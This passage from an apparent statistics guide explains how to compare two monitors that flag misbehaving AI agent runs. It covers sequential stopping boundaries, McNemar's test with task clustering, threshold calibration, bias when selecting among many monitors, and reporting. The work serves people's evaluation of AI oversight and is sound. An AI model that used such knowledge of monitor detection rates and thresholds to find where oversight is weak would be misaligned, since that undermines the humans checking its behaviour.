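In Kotawala's simulations, a test that spread its stake over many possible bets took about 1.8 to 2.3 times as many questions on average as a fixed-size test. Evaluators who know the maximum number of runs they can do don't need that many extra. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a sequential test with a preset maximum for comparing two robot-control programs. For programs with success rates of 40% and 56%, it reached a decision after 131 trials of each, while a method with no maximum took 192. Both methods reached a decision quickly when the gap was large. Within 100 trials of each program, neither could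 distinguish success rates of 68% and 76%, a gap as wide as the one between A and B.

### Building the stopping plan

The following plan is for a company that will replace B only if A is clearly better. It uses the 22% discordant share from the example.

The company first has to choose the smallest gain in detection rate that would make it switch monitors. This might be 5 percentage points, or 50 more detections per 1,000 misbehaving runs. Without such a figure, nobody can say when two monitors count as equal.

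As with the critic that interrupted agents, the value of those detections depends on what happens after an alarm. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* works this out for monitors that restart a coding agent when they expect it to fail. Let q be the agent's chance of success if it continues, and p the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds with the remaining budget. For a monitor that flags a share τ of failing runs and a share φ of successful ones, the change in the success rate is

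$$G = (1-q)\,\tau\,p - q\,\phi\,(1-p)$$

With q at 50%, τ at 90% and φ at 10%, the monitor is right 90% of the time. But restarting lowers the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points if fresh attempts never succeed, and raises it by 35 if they succeed 80% of the time. Raising the monitor's detection rate by 5 points adds 2 points to the agent's success rate in the second case and nothing in the first.

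The plan also needs a minimum number of runs and tasks, because a few unusual tasks could otherwise decide the result. Here the evaluator looks for the first time after 200 misbehaving runs, four from each of 50 tasks, with the tasks in random order. Since runs of the same task resemble each other, the evaluator should calculate A's lead in each task t (the runs that only A flags minus those that only B flags), called L_t, and use

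$$z = \frac{\sum_t L_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t L_t^2}}$$

With one run per task, this is McNemar's test. If the 44 discordant runs instead came in pairs from the same task, with A ahead by two on 15 tasks and B ahead by two on seven, z would fall from 2.41 to 1.71 and the p-value would rise to 0.09. Kotawala found a severe case of this clustering on a benchmark with 14 subjects. The estimated number of questions needed to separate two models rose from 432 to 13,621 after allowing for their difference being concentrated in certain subjects.

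Further looks come after 400, 600 and 800 runs, because the standard group-sequential cut-offs assume that looks are planned and equally spaced. The table converts the four-look cut-offs from the earlier section on sequential tests into the lead either monitor needs, assuming that 22% of runs are discordant and that runs are independent.

| Misbehaving runs | Lead needed, O'Brien–Fleming | Lead needed, Pocock |
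|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27 runs (13.5 points) | 16 runs (8.0 points) |
| 400 | 27 runs (6.8 points) | 23 runs (5.8 points) |
| 600 | 27 runs (4.5 points) | 28 runs (4.7 points) |
| 800 | 27 runs (3.4 points) | 32 runs (4.0 points) |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is easy to apply because it requires the same lead in runs at every look. In the example, A leads by 16 runs after 200, so the test would continue, whereas under Pocock's design it would end with a win for A. The stricter early boundary is better for this company because, under Pocock's design, any test that stops at the first look will show a difference of at least 8 points, even if the true difference is 5. With the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a monitor that is truly 5 points better wins about 85% of the time. If the true difference is 8 points, the test takes about 450 runs on average.

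The next entry is the boundary for practical equivalence. To conclude that two monitors are equivalent, the evaluator has to rule out a difference of 5 points in either direction, which means that the 90% interval for the difference must lie between −5 and +5. This interval leaves 5% on each side, and the true difference can be beyond only one of the two margins, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most about 5%. A non-significant difference isn't enough, since a small test will miss almost any difference. At 200 runs, the evaluator can't declare equivalence, because even a lead of zero has an interval of plus or minus 5.5 points. At 800 runs, the lead must be 18 runs or fewer. The plan allows this verdict only at the last look, so it needs no correction for repeated looks. Two equally good monitors would be declared equivalent about 80% of the time.

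A rule for giving up saves runs when A has almost no chance of winning. At 400 runs, the evaluator stops if B is ahead by 15 or more. From there, A would have about a 1% chance of reaching a lead of 27 by the end, even if it were truly 5 points better. If B is truly 5 points better, the rule ends about 70% of tests halfway. The rule can't increase the risk of wrongly choosing A, because it only removes chances for A to win.

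The evaluator can also give up if the monitors disagree far more often than expected. If they disagree on 40% of runs instead of 22%, the chance of detecting a 5-point difference within 800 runs falls from 85% to about 60%, and getting back to 85% would take about 1,450 runs. The evaluator can check this at the first look by counting the disagreements without looking at which monitor was right. Raising the limit in response is legitimate because the number of disagreements does not favour either monitor.

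This plan's budget limits the test to 800 misbehaving runs, which would cost $4,000 to $12,000 at the $5 to $15 per complex run mentioned earlier. Without a limit, the test could go on for a very long time, because a true difference of about 3 points is hard to classify. If either monitor leads by 19 to 26 runs at the limit, the result is undecided.

### When a fixed-size test is better

Stopping early saves runs, so it has little value when runs are easy to produce or already exist. If the company has 800 labelled transcripts in an archive, it should score all of them with both monitors. This takes only extra computing time for the monitors, and it narrows the 95% interval for the difference from about plus or minus 6.4 points at 200 runs to 3.2 at 800. It also avoids bias from early stopping, and the evaluator doesn't have to explain a stopping boundary.

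A fixed-size test is also simpler when all the results arrive together, for instance when a contractor labels the whole set before handing it over. The plan above suits live agent runs that cost several dollars each, or transcripts that experts have to label by hand. If the test has no agreed end, an e-value is better.

### Uncertain thresholds

McNemar's test treats both thresholds as exact, but the evaluator estimated them from benign runs. If A's threshold is too low and B's is too high, A will catch more misbehaviour without being a better monitor. The table shows how large this effect can be for a single monitor that detects 85% of misbehaving runs at a true false-alarm rate of 5%. The figures assume that the scores of benign and misbehaving runs follow two bell curves of equal width.

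| Benign runs used to set the threshold | True false-alarm rate, 95% range | Resulting detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.4% to 8.4% | 76% to 90% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% | 81% to 88% |
| 5,000 | 4.4% to 5.6% | 84% to 86% |

With 200 benign runs, a single monitor's measured result could fall anywhere in a 14-point range, which is wider than monitor A's 8-point lead. Using the same benign runs for both monitors helps if the monitors tend to give the same runs high suspicion scores, because the errors in their results then partly cancel in the comparison.

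To include this uncertainty, the evaluator can recalculate both thresholds inside the bootstrap, as METR did for its monitors, but redraw whole tasks instead of single runs. *hacktrace* redraws its test problems for both monitors together, which preserves the pairing, but keeps the fitted monitors and the labels fixed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) redraws both the calibration data and the test items to calculate intervals for detection rates. If the bootstrap interval is much wider than the ordinary one, the plan's boundaries are too lenient, and adding benign runs will help more than adding misbehaving ones.

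Another approach is to set the thresholds using the test data. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) does this to report detection at exactly 1%, 5% and 10% false alarms, and presents the result as a retrospective diagnostic. This approach makes the measured false-alarm rates equal, but a deployed monitor can't use the labels of future runs to set its threshold.

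Sometimes the company wants to compare two finished products whose thresholds the suppliers have already set. The thresholds are then part of the monitors and add no uncertainty. But the monitors' false-alarm rates will probably differ, so the evaluator has to compare both detection rates and false-alarm rates, and decide how many extra false alarms to accept for each extra detection.

### Choosing among several monitors

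The highest score among many monitors, or among many prompts for one monitor, is usually above the true detection rate. Suppose an evaluator tests ten monitors on the same 200 runs, and each has a true detection rate of 80%. With the correlation between monitors in the example (about 0.3), the highest score will average almost 84%.

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* tested 15 prompts on each of several models that classify images as safe or unsafe, and used training data to choose the best prompt for each model. For two of the models, the chosen prompt did worse than chance at ranking unsafe images above safe ones in the evaluation data.

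*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* reports a milder case. On seven programming tasks, restarting an agent after 16 calls to the model appeared to work best, raising the success rate by 2.3 percentage points over letting it continue to 30. The whole gain came from a single failed attempt on one task. The researchers then kept that cut-off fixed and tested it on 12 new tasks. It made no difference on seven easy ones and lowered the success rate on five hard ones from 4% to zero.

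To fix this, the evaluator can use one set of runs to pick the most promising candidate and estimate the discordant share, then run the stopping plan on fresh tasks with only that candidate and B. This leaves a single comparison, so the 5% error rate needs no adjustment.

If the evaluator instead wants a verdict on every candidate, they have to divide the error rate among the comparisons. Kotawala calculates that 40 comparisons need about 2.1 times as many runs as a single comparison. Comparing ten candidates with B, but not with each other, needs about 1.7 times as many. Neither correction removes the bias in the winner's reported detection rate, so fresh runs are still useful afterwards.

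### When the result is undecided

If a test must produce a winner, the result will sometimes be due to chance. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* therefore allows three decisions: restart the agent, let it continue, or abstain. It calculates an exact interval for the success rate of restarting and another for continuing, and recommends one of them only if the intervals do not overlap. With M comparisons, each interval has an error rate of α/(2M), so the probability of any wrong recommendation stays below α.

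The researchers applied this rule to 130 earlier runs, with five attempts for each combination of task and model. They examined six possible restart times, which gave 156 comparisons, and at least one run was still in progress in 103 of them. The rule abstained in all 103, mostly because the samples were small. Showing that a success rate is below 10% requires 42 attempts without a success for a single decision, or 90 for each decision when there are 156, but each combination had only five.

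The same approach works for choosing between monitors, but the rule is stricter than necessary. In the 200-run example, A's interval would start at about 78% and B's would end at about 83%. Because these overlap, the rule would select neither monitor, although McNemar's test finds a significant difference. Separate intervals ignore the pairing and can overlap even when the monitors clearly differ. An interval for the difference is more efficient. Here, the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 14.4 percentage points, if the evaluator set the number of runs at 200 in advance.

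Abstaining also doesn't mean that the existing choice is right. If the restart rule abstains, the agent continues by default, but nobody has shown that continuing is better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) similarly says that a non-significant result in its own comparisons should be read as "no evidence of effect at n=400", not as the absence of an effect. In Kotawala's comparisons, which used benchmarks of roughly 1,200 to 10,000 questions, no difference of 2 points or less had the usual 80% chance of being detected, so failing to detect one doesn't show that the models are equal.

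An undecided result can still support a decision. Suppose A leads by 24 runs after the full 800. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated as if the sample size had been fixed at 800, is roughly −0.2 to 6.2 percentage points, so A is unlikely to be noticeably worse and may be considerably better. A company that can switch for free could reasonably choose A, while one that would find switching expensive should keep B. The evaluator should still record the comparison as undecided. Anyone who wants to continue it needs a new plan, because adding runs until the lead reaches 27 would be optional stopping.

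### What to report

The report should give all four counts from the paired table, overall and for each task, because readers can't reconstruct the test from two detection rates. Publishing the result of each run, as Kotawala recommends, also lets them check the clustering. For each monitor, the report also has to state the threshold, the number of benign runs used to set it, the false-alarm rate on separate benign runs, and how many errors or refusals occurred and how they were counted. If a language model supplied the labels, the report should give its accuracy separately for the kinds of runs on which the monitors disagree.

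Readers also need the run horizon, the smallest difference that mattered, the planned looks and boundaries, and the looks actually taken. The verdict should be one of those listed in the plan (A better, B better, equivalent or undecided), reported with the difference, its interval and the reason for stopping. If the result is undecided, it helps to add the smallest difference that the test had an 80% chance of detecting, which is about 9 points for a fixed test of 200 runs like the one above. The evaluator should also report how many monitors, prompts and thresholds they tried before this comparison, and whether they had used any of the comparison's runs to choose among them.
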